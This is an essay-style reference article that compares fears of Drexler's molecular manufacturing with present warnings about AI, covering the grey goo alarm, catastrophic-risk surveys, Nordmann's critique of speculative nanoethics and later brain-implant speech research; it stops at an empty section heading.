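# Disanalogies between molecular manufacturing and AI as speculative risk technologies

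## What was molecular manufacturing, and why is it held up as a precedent for AI risk?

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of making products with programmable machines, measured in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), that would place atoms or small molecules one at a time. The engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced the idea to general readers in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), and some supporters now prefer the name atomically precise manufacturing. Around 2000, the proposal led to a fear that such machines might copy themselves without limit and consume all life on Earth. Nobody has yet built one, and the fear faded. In the 2020s, as warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) grew louder, several writers returned to the episode for lessons, and some took it as a reason to distrust the new warnings.

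### Assemblers and grey goo

Most of what is called "nanotechnology" has nothing to do with Drexler's machines. Edge's *Molecular Manufacturing* lists motor oils, sunscreens, lipstick and a $420 skin cream among the products that use the word as a selling point. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* distinguishes the radical kind that Drexler proposed, which was the kind feared in 2000, from incremental and evolutionary nanotechnology, which include quantum dots for better lasers and capsules that release a drug on demand.

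Drexler's scheme centred on the assembler, a general-purpose building machine at the nanometre scale. Chemists normally make a substance by mixing vast numbers of molecules and letting them collide at random, and they control the outcome through temperature, solvent and catalyst. An assembler would instead use a tiny, program-controlled arm to pick up a reactive molecule and press it onto a chosen spot on the workpiece, so that a bond formed only there. The arm would then fetch the next piece. Forming chemical bonds by mechanical positioning is called mechanosynthesis, and every other part of the scheme depends on it.

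Drexler's best evidence that something like molecular manufacturing could work was the living cell, which is full of molecular machines such as the ribosome, which builds proteins according to genetic instructions. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* makes the same point with bacteria, which already take apart the matter around them, molecule by molecule, and turn it into more bacteria. Drexler's machines would do this kind of work with rigid parts, as in mechanical engineering, rather than with soft proteins in water, as cells do.

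A single assembler, handling one molecule at a time, would take an impractically long time to make anything large enough to see. The proposed solution was for assemblers to build more assemblers, doubling their number each round, so that one became more than a million after twenty rounds. A machine that makes working copies of itself from materials in its surroundings is called a replicator. Drexler imagined what might happen if replicators escaped. In University of Toronto Magazine's summary of the scenario, they would draw power from the sun, drift on the wind, feed on naturally occurring chemicals and consume every living thing. Drexler called the residue "grey goo".

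### How the alarm rose and faded

According to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, Drexler predicted assemblers in about thirty years. For more than a decade, the dangers of assemblers mainly concerned futurists and, according to *A Map of the Nanoworld* (2005), science fiction writers. They reached a much wider audience in 2000, when Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. *Techno-pipe dreams*, by the science writer Philip Ball, says that Joy also feared intelligent robots, but that nanotechnology in Drexler's sense worried him most. Joy proposed giving up the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". In the same year, President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the main American funding programme for nanotechnology.

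Others soon took up Joy's theme. In Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), swarms of tiny robots attack the characters. Ball, in *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction*, reported at the time that lobbying groups were calling for a moratorium, that the British government had commissioned a safety report, and that its science minister's own worries centred on grey goo. Maynard and Dudley (2023), in The Conversation, also describe public protests and a bombing campaign by environmental extremists against nanotechnology researchers. How far the alarm spread among ordinary people is less clear. Nerlich (2018) observes that the public outcry academics had expected never came, and that general awareness of nanotechnology stayed low. Both accounts can be true if the alarm was confined to technologists, campaigners, novelists and a few officials, as it seems to have been.

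The best-known scientific objection came from Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene. In 2001 he argued that assemblers were chemically impossible. To control a reaction, a machine would have to manage all the atoms around the reaction site at once, and its arms, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit. The arms would also be too sticky, because an atom would often bond to the arm carrying it and not come off. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that grip single atoms. His assemblers would position reactive molecules, and enzymes and ribosomes already bring molecules together without fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and that a machine limited to water-based chemistry could not make most of what Drexler had promised. Their exchange ended in 2003 without agreement, and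 Drexler's defenders still hold that Smalley refuted a design Drexler had never proposed.

If Smalley had been right, the promise and the danger of molecular manufacturing would both have disappeared. In fact, people lost interest in both without any decisive test. Nerlich dates the peak of the excitement to 2003–2006 and describes a gradual decline afterwards. Funding continued, and *NNI at 20 years* puts cumulative American public investment at about $40 billion by 2023, but this was spread over a wide field that included almost none of Drexler's programme. Drexler himself moved away from grey goo. He later argued that a factory that builds with molecular precision does not need free-roaming machines that live off the landscape, and that anyone who wanted such a machine would have to build it deliberately. Phoenix and Treder (2008), in *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, likewise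 traced the main dangers of molecular manufacturing to its wide availability and deliberate misuse.

### When the two risks stood side by side

Specialists in catastrophic risk continued to rank nanotechnology alongside AI after public fear of nanotechnology had waned. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) named "nanotech systems and machine intelligence" together as technologies that could decide whether humanity has a future. Bostrom (2009) still listed weapons made by molecular nanotechnology next to superintelligent machines, meaning AI systems that far exceed humans in nearly all cognitive work.

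Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants at a conference in Oxford for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median guess for human extinction was 5% from molecular nanotechnology weapons and 5% from superintelligent AI. Respondents thought nanotechnology weapons were more likely than AI to cause smaller disasters, with median guesses of 25% for nanotechnology weapons and 10% for AI killing at least a million people, and 10% and 5% for killing at least a billion.

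These figures are weak evidence about the risks themselves. The survey was informal, its respondents had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe, and the report omits non-responses and the number of participants. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves advise taking the results with a grain of salt. The survey is still a useful record of opinion in one small community. Accounts of the episode tend to leave out that the median chance of extinction from the worst nanotechnology accident, the category that includes grey goo, was only 0.5%. The median for AI was ten times as high, the same as for nanotechnology used by an attacker.

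Later estimates assign different levels of risk to molecular manufacturing and AI. *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015) still counted both among the emerging risks, but its probabilities for the two, as recorded in Aird's (2020) database of such estimates, already differed widely. A series of questions opened in 2018 on the forecasting site Metaculus lets forecasters rate the dangers separately. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2022, figures updated September 2023) collects the answers, weighted by each forecaster's past record.

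| Estimate | Outcome | Nanotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Human extinction before 2100 | 5% (weapons), 0.5% (accident) | 5% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Extinction, or collapse without recovery, within 100 years | 0.01% | 0–10% |
| *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, June 2022 | Loss of at least 95% of humanity, from a catastrophe before 2100 | 0.06% | 1.56% |
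| *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, September 2023 | The same | 0.01% | 3.39% |

The rows do not track a single quantity over time, because different people answered different questions. Pamlin and Armstrong call their numbers placeholders, and Aird warns that many estimators had probably seen one another's figures. Metaculus also gives forecasters who want points a reason to enter very low numbers, because nobody will be left to score a forecast of extinction that comes true. But this should lower the figures for both technologies, so it does little to explain the gap between them, which grew from 26 to one in 2022 to hundreds to one a year later.

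The divergence was visible by 2015, so the language models of the 2020s cannot be its only cause. It also concerns likelihood far more than severity. In Metaculus's *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), forecasters in November 2025 gave nanotechnology a 2% chance of being the cause if a global catastrophe occurs, against 28% for AI. But they gave a 48% chance that a nanotechnology catastrophe, if one happened, would kill at least 95% of humanity.

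### The precedent argument

The precedent argument is the inference that warnings about AI deserve discounting because similar warnings about molecular manufacturing came to nothing. Few writers set it out in full. Its steps are these:

1. Around 2000, technically informed people warned that molecular manufacturing could destroy humanity.
2. Nothing of the kind happened, and hardly anyone fears it now.
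3. Present warnings about advanced AI are of the same kind.
4. Therefore the warnings about AI are probably false too.

Ball comes closest to this strong form in *Techno-pipe dreams*, where he finds in Joy's essay much the same concerns that some Silicon Valley leaders now voice about AI, and asks readers not to let the Valley's "magical thinking" trick them again. He criticises the promise of salvation as much as the threat of doom. The physicist Richard Jones holds a more guarded version in *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*. He recalls a 2005 meeting of Drexler's followers where most people expected abundance, the end of ageing and a merger with intelligent machines. He finds "close to zero progress" towards Drexler's nanotechnology since then, and extends his scepticism to the visions of all-powerful AI that circulate in the same circles. But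 he stops short of the full conclusion, and in *The slow road to digital matter* he grants that nobody can doubt the huge progress AI has made in twenty years.

The second premise is true but weaker than it looks. Someone who gives a disaster a 5% chance by 2100 thinks it probably won't happen, and a couple of decades without one is barely evidence against that estimate. The forecasts that failed were about when certain capabilities would arrive. Drexler's thirty-year forecast expired in 2016, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, as Jones notes, expected "full molecular nanotechnology" by about 2025. The episode is therefore a precedent for technologists being wrong about what engineers will soon be able to build, and only indirectly for their being wrong about danger.

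One case is also weak support for a general rule about warnings. Time's *The dark side of science* recalls that in 1933 Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the practical use of nuclear energy as "moonshine"; the first atomic bombs fell twelve years later. The nanotechnology case is not wholly independent of the AI case, either. *Identifying Nanotechnology in Society* (2006) contends that many fears of robotics and AI, already decades old, had simply moved to nanotechnology. If that is right, the grey goo alarm was partly an older fear of intelligent machines, and its collapse may tell us more about nanotechnology than about whether that older fear is justified.

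People who make the weak form of the argument treat nanotechnology as a lesson in how to govern a new technology, and draw no conclusion about whether the warnings are true. Maynard and Dudley are the clearest example. They call nanotechnology and AI "a world apart" in their details but think the challenges of developing them responsibly are very similar. They say nanotechnology did well because its promoters feared a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops, and so brought in people from outside the field: social scientists, campaigners, standards bodies and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. A 2003 US law made broad participation part of federal policy. They complain that AI policy has relied on company chief executives and technical experts.

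Others make the same comparison but draw different lessons from it. The World Economic Forum (2017) cites a Greenpeace campaigner who regretted that his side had spent years treating nanotechnology as a single "ology" instead of working out which parts of it were worth worrying about. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* studies what happens to a field when its grand public image collapses, and explicitly declines to predict that AI will fail.

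The weak form also has problems. Nerlich leaves open whether nanotechnology stayed calm because of public engagement or in spite of it. The institutions that Maynard and Dudley praise worked on tangible matters such as health, environmental effects and regulation, since there were no assemblers to govern. Their success therefore shows little about how such institutions would cope with a technology that could kill everyone. But the weak form gives no reason to discount warnings about AI. If anything, it presupposes that AI is real and consequential enough to need governing, so only the strong form supports discounting them.

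### Which differences count

A disanalogy is a difference between two cases that weakens the inference from one to the other. Assemblers would have been invisible, while AI systems run in warehouse-sized buildings, but this difference matters only if size had something to do with why the nanotechnology fear came to nothing. For the argument to work, its third premise must be that warnings about AI resemble the earlier warnings in whatever made those fail, so a disanalogy is relevant when it bears on that cause. Even a relevant disanalogy only removes a reason for discounting the warnings about AI, and does not show that they are correct.

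The lesson for AI depends on why molecular manufacturing never arrived, and people who know the field disagree about the reason. Jones groups the explanations as political, practical or conceptual. For the comparison with AI, it is more useful to ask whether the technology was impossible, whether it was possible but nobody seriously tried, or whether it is merely late.

Smalley held that molecular manufacturing was impossible. Jones makes the more careful claim that its design borrowed the wrong principles. At the scale of a cell, molecules jostle constantly, surfaces stick together and water behaves like a thick syrup, so parts modelled on ordinary machinery work badly. If either man is right, the warnings failed because they depended on a capability that is impossible or extremely hard to achieve, and the lesson for AI is to ask whether its dangers also depend on a capability that nobody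 has demonstrated. A natural example will not settle that question. Drexler could point to the cell as proof that molecular machines are possible, just as believers in human-level AI point to the brain, but that proof did not bring the assembler any closer.

Supporters of Drexler give the second explanation. J. Storrs Hall, the best known of them, argues that established scientists diverted the funding to conventional materials research, and that a billion dollars a year for a decade would have produced molecular manufacturing. If Hall is right, the danger never arrived because nobody made a large enough effort to build the technology, which is no reassurance about technologies that do attract large efforts. Fear of grey goo may even have helped prevent the danger by putting funders off, in which case the warning was not a false alarm. Jones reasonably replies that American academic politics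 did not bind Europe, Korea, Japan or China, and that some other country would probably have supplied the money if money alone had been lacking. His reply is evidence that suppression was not the whole explanation, but it does not show that anyone made the full attempt.

The remaining possibility is that molecular manufacturing has yet to arrive. Jones sees little progress on the six practical obstacles he first described in 2005. But chemists have built molecular motors, for which Ben Feringa shared a Nobel Prize in 2016, and researchers in the field that Ned Seeman founded can fold DNA into structures specified by computer. Both place matter with atomic precision, though neither works the way Drexler had in mind. If the technology is late, the forecasters of 1986 and 2005 were wrong about dates, and the precedent gives reason to doubt only the dates in forecasts about AI. AI has been late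 before. Ball remarks that when Joy wrote his essay, AI was the technology that "didn't seem to be getting very far".

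## What did the critics of speculative nanoethics claim, and how have their examples fared?

While chemists and engineers argued about whether assemblers could work, a second debate began about what society should do if assemblers and other expected advances in nanotechnology became real. Alfred Nordmann, a German philosopher and historian of science, thought much of this second debate was a mistake. In *If and Then* (2007), he called it speculative ethics, by which he meant ethical debate that treats a merely possible technology as if it were on its way.

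He mainly criticized ethical discussion of human enhancement in a strong sense, meaning technology that would remove the limits of the human body and mind, for example by abolishing ageing or linking brains directly to machines. He did not object to ethical discussion of cosmetic surgery or Viagra, whose effects people can already obtain. He treats molecular manufacturing and artificial intelligence as further cases of the same faulty reasoning.

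Two years later he returned to the subject with Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science policy, in *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip 2009). They recall that in 2003 three researchers in Toronto had complained that ethics lagged behind nanoscience. By 2009 nanoethics had its own journal, at least ten books and more than a hundred papers and reports, and Nordmann and Rip thought that ethics had got ahead of the science. The two papers make six claims, and a reader can accept some without the others. Four concern the evidence that a technology is coming, and two concern the drawbacks of discussing it too early.

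### How a possible future comes to look certain

Nordmann's central charge is foreshortening, a slide from "if this were possible" to "since this is coming". Typical arguments of this kind are that if molecular manufacturing becomes achievable within 20 to 50 years, society must prepare for an age of abundance and reorganise its economies, or that if machines increasingly act on their own, legislators must change the criminal codes to hold machines responsible. The reader ends up thinking about economies and criminal codes, although nobody has shown that the condition will hold.

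Nordmann thinks the fault is clearest in arguments about life extension. He accepts that if people could ever defeat ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He objects when this becomes an accusation against anyone who doubts that the research will succeed. Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for research against ageing, had said he saw no difference between saving a life through medicine and saving it by defeating ageing. On that view, even a remote chance of success creates a duty to fund the work now.

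This criticism is hard to dispute logically, since a true conditional statement is not evidence that its "if" clause is true. But someone with separate evidence for the "if" clause can supply the missing step, and a foreshortened argument can have a true conclusion even without it.

Enthusiasts often tried to supply the missing step with a growth curve. According to Moore's law, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, and Kurzweil and others had extended the pattern to technology in general. Nordmann replies that Moore's law is not a law of nature or history, since it held partly because the chip industry used it as a roadmap and worked to keep up with it. He says the general curves have no standing among academic historians of technology, but admits that historians had ignored them more than refuted them. In *Against nanoethics*, a Soft Machines blog post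 about a meeting with Nordmann, Jones lists Nordmann's proposal that a committee of historians and statisticians assess Kurzweil's thesis. Nordmann was therefore objecting to people relying on the curves before anyone had checked them, which leaves open the possibility that a particular curve would hold up.

Nordmann's third claim is that many promises about nanotechnology assume, without examination, that whatever is physically possible is also technically possible. Something is physically possible if it breaks no law of nature, and technically possible if people can build it. He cites the logician Alasdair Urquhart, who similarly complained that philosophers of mind reason about imaginary computers that exist in a mathematical sense, without asking whether anyone could build a device with the necessary resources. Drexler's appeal to the living cell has the same weakness.

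The fourth claim is that advocates of enhancement reversed the burden of proof. People who warn of a danger normally have to give reasons for believing in it, but Nordmann thinks that Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord put this burden on the doubters. In their reversal test, someone who opposes raising human intelligence must say whether lowering it would be better. A person who rejects both changes seems to think that the present level is ideal, and must explain why or admit a bias towards the status quo. Nordmann likens this shift in the burden of proof to the creationist demand that biologists either prove evolution absolutely or accept creationism as an equal. The comparison is unfair to the reversal test, which is about whether greater intelligence would be good. Someone can fail the test and still reasonably believe that no drug or implant will raise intelligence soon.

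Nordmann has a better case against a remark about AI. In a 2006 essay, Bostrom wrote that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI "is making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". He concluded that it was important to consider the alternative that intelligent machines would arrive within 50 years. Nordmann accuses him of inferring that the two outcomes are equally likely just because neither is certain.

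Bostrom claimed less than that, saying only that confidence was unwarranted in either direction and asking people to consider a possibility, not to act as if it were certain. A planner who ignores the possibility of human-level AI by 2050 is also relying on a forecast, without defending it. But Nordmann is right that the passage contains no evidence from AI research as it stood in 2006. Bostrom could have written the same sentence about assemblers, or any other technology that nobody can rule out, so it doesn't help anyone decide which technology to study first.

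### What early debate costs

The editors of a 2007 book on nanoethics replied to critics of speculation that advanced nanotechnology might be a remote possibility, but its scenarios "appear so disruptive that they merit consideration". According to Nordmann and Rip, the editors reasoned that it is better to raise a concern that proves irrelevant than to be caught unprepared.

Nordmann and Rip answer that ethical concern is, in Nordmann's phrase, a scarce resource, and that time spent on improbable futures is taken from developments already under way. Their main example is deep-brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that deliver current to the brain. It greatly helps some patients with Parkinson's disease, but it can also alter mood and even personality. Nordmann and Rip thought that nanoethicists had mostly overlooked it. They say much the same of remote monitoring, which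 was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals. Nordmann had earlier given electronic tags, "smart" environments and new materials as examples, and noted how much plastics had changed the twentieth century.

The two papers don't give enough evidence for this argument. The amount of ethical concern is not fixed, since by Nordmann and Rip's own account the field has grown since 2003. They do not count how many of the hundred-odd papers were speculative, or show that the people who wrote them would otherwise have studied deep-brain stimulation. Still, time and grants spent on one subject are not available for another. Whether speculative work justifies that loss depends on how likely and how serious the remote danger is. Other philosophers soon disputed Nordmann's verdict on that point.

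The last of the six claims is that ethicists make a technology more credible by discussing it. When philosophers debate whether everyone should have access to a treatment for ageing, the audience assumes that somebody is close to having one. Even those who condemn such a future help to make it believable. Nordmann and Rip conclude that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology are the first to call for ethical study of their predictions. Research programmes had meanwhile created demand for nanoethics, and ethicists responded with too much speculation. The public, alarmed by the wildest predictions, could then come to distrust ordinary research in nanoscience.

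This may well describe how hype spreads, but Nordmann and Rip offer no data for it. It also has no bearing on whether a given technology will arrive. If promoters gain from an ethical debate, that is a reason to check their predictions more carefully, but the predictions could still prove right or wrong.

Nordmann and Rip accept the use of imaginary cases, which have a long history in philosophy. Descartes, for example, imagined an evil demon who deceives the senses, and people did not treat it as a real threat. Nordmann is happy for people to discuss immortality or molecular manufacturing in the same way, to find out what they value, but he objects when they present the exercise as foresight. For debates about the real future, Nordmann and Rip recommend scrutinizing promises more closely and discussing separate technologies separately. Antibacterial surfaces and smaller computer chips raise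 different questions, which are obscured when people debate "nanotechnology" as a single subject.

### Why Nordmann accepts concern about global warming

Warnings about global warming also concern the future, but Nordmann accepts them as legitimate for two reasons. First, the public and politicians took care to satisfy themselves that the warming trend was real, or at least highly plausible. Second, the forecast does not depend on entirely new capabilities or dramatic breakthroughs in basic science. It uses a physical model to calculate the consequences of conditions that people have already created.

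He also approves of how the debate proceeded. The statement that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if present trends continue has the same "if ... then" form as the arguments he attacks. But people who heard such statements asked whether the trend would continue and what might stop it, which are questions about the past and present, instead of starting an ethics of underwater living. Nordmann doubted that governments were doing enough but thought they were at least discussing the right thing.

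The comparison gives a two-part test for warnings about a technology. A warning deserves attention, as the one about global warming did, if somebody has checked that the trend behind it is real and if the feared outcome follows from that trend without a new capability or a scientific breakthrough.

The second part is very demanding. Greenhouse gases warm the planet without any new invention, but almost any forecast about a new technology assumes one. Read strictly, the test would have ruled out the 1939 warnings about atomic bombs, because physicists had only just discovered nuclear fission and nobody had yet produced a chain reaction. A looser version would depend on how large the missing steps are and whether anyone knows how to take them. That is a better test, but reasonable people will disagree about the results.

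Elsewhere in the paper, Nordmann suggests an easier test, that an extrapolation is worth discussing if it is used to justify currently funded research. This would admit many more subjects, including brain implants and some biomedical research that treated cells as machinery in need of repair, both of which had funding in 2006. Even on these subjects, he wanted critics to examine what the researchers were then claiming and assuming, and to leave the imagined results aside.

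### Communication by brain implant

One of Nordmann's examples can be checked because it includes numbers and a date. It comes from the draft minutes of a 2006 workshop on brain–computer interfaces, devices that turn signals from the brain into commands for a computer. Completely immobilised patients had learned to spell words on a screen by concentrating. In 2002 they could transmit 2 bits of information a minute. By 2006 they could transmit 40, which Nordmann equates with five letters, or roughly one word. According to the minutes, communication might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate.

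Conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, so the projection required a 160-fold increase in fourteen years, or a doubling about every 23 months, close to the pace of Moore's law. From 2002 to 2006 the speed had doubled about every eleven months, and at that rate patients would have reached the speed of speech by about 2013. The projection was therefore more cautious than the trend behind it, though that trend consisted of only two measurements.

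Nordmann praised the therapeutic progress but objected to the projection. He objected in general to borrowing Moore's law for other fields, and he also argued that thoughts posed a particular problem because they have meaning. After centuries of trying, scientists had not clearly made any progress in locating thoughts as physical objects in the brain, and some promising theories hold that meanings exist only between people, not inside any one head. He saw no existing trend that led from operating a device by concentration to communicating thoughts as fluently as speech. He concluded that until the debates about thought and meaning were settled, the research would not be on a trajectory like Moore's law.

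The projection failed. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reports that until 2020, people with implants communicated by moving a cursor or clicking on letters. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* describes one line of that work, which reached an average of 8 words a minute, a twentieth of the speed of conversation. A paralysed man later reached 18 words a minute by imagining that he was writing letters with a pen.

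Researchers then turned to decoding attempted speech. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) describes work with a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. She tried to say each sentence while electrodes recorded neurons in a part of her brain that controls the speech muscles. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimated which speech sound she was attempting, and a language model combined these estimates with the statistics of English to find the most probable words. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, she communicated at 62 words a minute, and the system got 23.8% of the words wrong. Another group reached a median of 78 words a minute in the same year, but with a vocabulary of 1,024 words and, according to *From deep brain stimulation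 to brain–computer interfaces*, an error rate of 25%.

Accuracy then improved, and the system moved out of the laboratory. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) followed a man with ALS who used such an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job. He rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct. In formal tests, in which he repeated sentences from a screen, the system identified more than 99% of the words when he tried to speak aloud, at about 31 words a minute, and 96.5% when he mouthed them silently, at about 50 words a minute.

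In 2026, six years after the projected date, the best-documented user communicates at about a third of conversational speed. Nordmann was right to distrust the date, and right that incremental improvements to spelling by concentration would not lead to speech, since the large gains came from decoding a different kind of signal.

His objection about meaning fared worse. Willett and colleagues decoded attempts to move the jaw, larynx, lips and tongue, and used a statistical model of English to resolve many of the ambiguities. They did not need to know what a thought is or where the brain stores it. Nordmann had identified a real obstacle to transmitting thoughts, but fast communication turned out not to require transmitting them. Arguments that a goal is out of reach until a deep problem is solved can fail in this way, because engineers may find a way to get most of the practical benefit without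 solving the problem.

The result also gives little support to the larger hopes of 2006. Nordmann calculated that if the growth continued, everyone would be able to communicate faster than before by 2025. But the implants have gone to severely paralysed people in clinical trials, and *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026) still describes the technology as experimental and dependent on substantial equipment and specialist support. Nordmann had predicted that healthy people would have little use for an invasive implant when cheaper devices, such as data gloves, could do similar work. The speech trials don't contradict him, because they restore an ability that illness took away, and he had always distinguished such therapy from enhancement.

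### Reading private thoughts

If a computer can pick words out of brain activity, it might pick out words the person meant to keep private. Lawyers and data protection officials in Germany held a conference on this in November 2006. Nordmann and Rip considered the worry premature. They argued that the brain is plastic, so many of its functions have no simple location, and it may adapt to an implant unpredictably. They added that sensors and imaging were improving quickly, but reading thoughts would also require advances in linguistics, cognitive psychology and the philosophy of mind, which tend to progress much more slowly.

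Sixteen years later, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested the question experimentally. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* studied inner speech, the silent talking to oneself that many people experience. The four participants included the people from both speech trials above. Three of them imagined saying sentences from a 50-word vocabulary while a computer decoded them in real time, getting 14% to 33% of the words wrong. With the 125,000-word vocabulary, which two people tried, error rates ranged from 26% to 54%. A decoder trained only on attempted speech also recognised inner speech at better than chance rates, so an ordinary speech implant might pick up words that its user never tried to say.

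These participants were deliberately imagining the words. Kunz and colleagues used a memory task to test whether the implant could also pick up inner speech that nobody had asked for. One participant saw a sequence of three arrows, then moved a joystick in the same directions. Many people would remember such a sequence by silently repeating "up, right, up", and the researchers could decode the directions from a speech area of her brain before she moved. They could not do so when she had to remember a drawing of lines that called for similar hand movements, so the signal probably came from words rather than from planning the movement. In another task, two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoded numbers rose as the count went on.

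The decoder did worse with free thought. When the researchers asked people to think about something verbal, such as a favourite film quotation, it produced more words than when they asked them to clear their minds, but the output was mostly gibberish. Decoding also required brain surgery, a cooperative participant and many hours of recorded training data. The routine reading of thoughts that nanoethicists discussed in the 2000s does not exist.

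A narrower version of the worry has nevertheless become a practical design problem, and engineers have started to solve it. Kunz and colleagues trained a decoder for attempted speech to ignore inner speech. For users who prefer to imagine their words, they made a decoder that stays locked until the user silently says a keyword. The man in the study by Card and colleagues could switch on a privacy mode that stopped data recording. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information derived from it, and in 2024 Colorado and California brought neural data under their privacy laws. However, laws are poor evidence of what a technology can do, because legislators, like philosophers, can treat a merely possible technology as if it were on its way.

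Nordmann and Rip could say that people dealt with the problem only once there were devices to examine, and then had real recordings to work from. Their opponents could reply that the researchers knew what to look for because others had raised the question early. We can't tell which side is right, because nobody can rerun the period without the early debate. But the reason Nordmann and Rip gave for expecting a long wait has held up badly. Decoding did not depend on slow advances in the philosophy of mind, for the same reason that it did not require a theory of meaning.

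### Life extension, and what the examples can show

As Nordmann expected, indefinite life extension has not been achieved. Two decades after de Grey's remarks, no treatment stops human ageing. Nordmann also quotes a 2006 article in *The Guardian*, which called the idea that people would have a life expectancy of 110 and routinely use brain implants and memory enhancements within 30 years "anything but" far-fetched. That forecast has a decade left, but life expectancy is only in the mid-eighties even in the longest-lived countries. Molecular manufacturing and the age of abundance it was supposed to bring have not arrived either.

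These outcomes count only slightly in Nordmann's favour. Most imagined technologies fail to appear within twenty years, so a critic who doubted all of them would usually be right without any special insight. Treatments that haven't appeared by 2026 may also still appear later.

Someone applying the critique today would want it to separate the concerns that deserve attention from the rest. On the evidence of 2006, fast communication by brain implant and indefinite life extension both fail the test drawn from global warming, because neither had a well-checked trend leading to the predicted result and both depended on capabilities that nobody had. Brain-implant communication has since arrived in part, while indefinite life extension has not arrived at all. These two cases refute the idea that a technology can be ignored for good once its advocates have argued badly for it, but they are too few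 to show how often the test gives the wrong result.

Nordmann chose his examples to illustrate a fault in reasoning rather than sampling them systematically from the forecasts of the time. Whether a technology has "arrived" depends partly on how it is defined, since decoding speech is different from reading thoughts. The result also depends on the date of the check. In 2019, when implants were still limited to cursors and spellers, the same example would have looked like a complete success for the sceptic. A fair test would take every technology that ethicists discussed around 2006, sort the list by Nordmann's criteria without knowledge of the outcomes, and compare how many of the accepted and the rejected technologies arrived.

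Nordmann mainly asked whether people had good enough reasons to treat a technology as imminent, rather than which technologies would succeed. The answer depends on the evidence at the time. For speech implants, the answer was no in 2006, when the evidence was two measurements and a borrowed law. By 2023 the answer had changed, because researchers had decoded sentences from a large vocabulary at 62 words a minute. A verdict of "too speculative" therefore has to be reviewed whenever the evidence changes, and it can't be applied to another technology just because that technology has attracted similar promises.

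## Does it matter that AI systems exist and molecular assemblers do not?

Hundreds of millions of people use AI systems, and nobody has built an assembler. This is the most obvious disanalogy between the two cases, and it seems to weaken the precedent argument, since the old warnings were about an imaginary machine. The contrast is only partial, though, because one step of molecular manufacturing now works in a laboratory, and the gravest warnings about AI describe superintelligent systems rather than the ones people use today.

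### How far molecular manufacturing got

The most direct attempt to follow Drexler's plan came from the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose network of researchers that Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started in 2000. Its long-term goal was a nanofactory, a machine, perhaps small enough to fit on a desk, that would turn simple feedstocks such as natural gas into products made of diamond and similarly stiff materials. The group first had to make diamond by mechanosynthesis. It would then have to join the parts into larger components, run millions of assembly lines in parallel, and develop software to design such machines.

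The group concentrated on mechanosynthesis, and in 2007 it finished a three-year computer study of 65 reaction sequences and nine molecular tools for making diamond and related materials. By 2010 it had 25 participants in four countries, but it valued their time and equipment at about $0.2 million a year until 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010. The total was less than $4 million in a decade, which supports Hall's complaint that nobody made a serious attempt.

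Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the main experimental test of diamond mechanosynthesis. The Nanofactory Collaboration announced that a British research council had given him £1.53 million over five years, starting in October 2008, to find out whether it was possible. According to Foresight Institute's *mechanical manipulation of silicon dimers on a silicon surface video*, his group mechanically manipulated pairs of silicon atoms. No comparable success with diamond followed. *Mechanochemistry at the Single Bond Limit*, a 2015 grant proposal by Moriarty, Jarvis and colleagues, set the smaller goal of building a single nanoparticle one atom at a time, and still called it "exceptionally challenging".

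The stall did not show that Smalley was right. The British funding ended in 2013, and some of the remaining work was happening inside a private company. A firm called Nanofactory Corporation was active by 2008, according to a biography of one of its scientists in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. Canadian Bank Note Company, which makes currency and passports, bought the firm in 2017 and turned it into CBN Nano Technologies, based in Ottawa. Freitas and Merkle have co-written recent papers from the company.

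In 2019 the Canadian government put 40 million Canadian dollars into the company's 220-million-dollar project. The Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019) promised commercial-scale atomically precise manufacturing, with fraud-proof security features as an early use and better medicine and solar power among later ones. Ottawa Business Journal's *Ottawa nano-tech firm lands $40M from feds to manufacture better bills* reported that the company's own stated aim was more modest, to find out whether anyone could manufacture with atomic accuracy at all. Henderson's *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification* (2019) reported that the project would last five years. The company's main experimental results appeared after that period, between August 2025 and June 2026.

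### What the new experiments achieved

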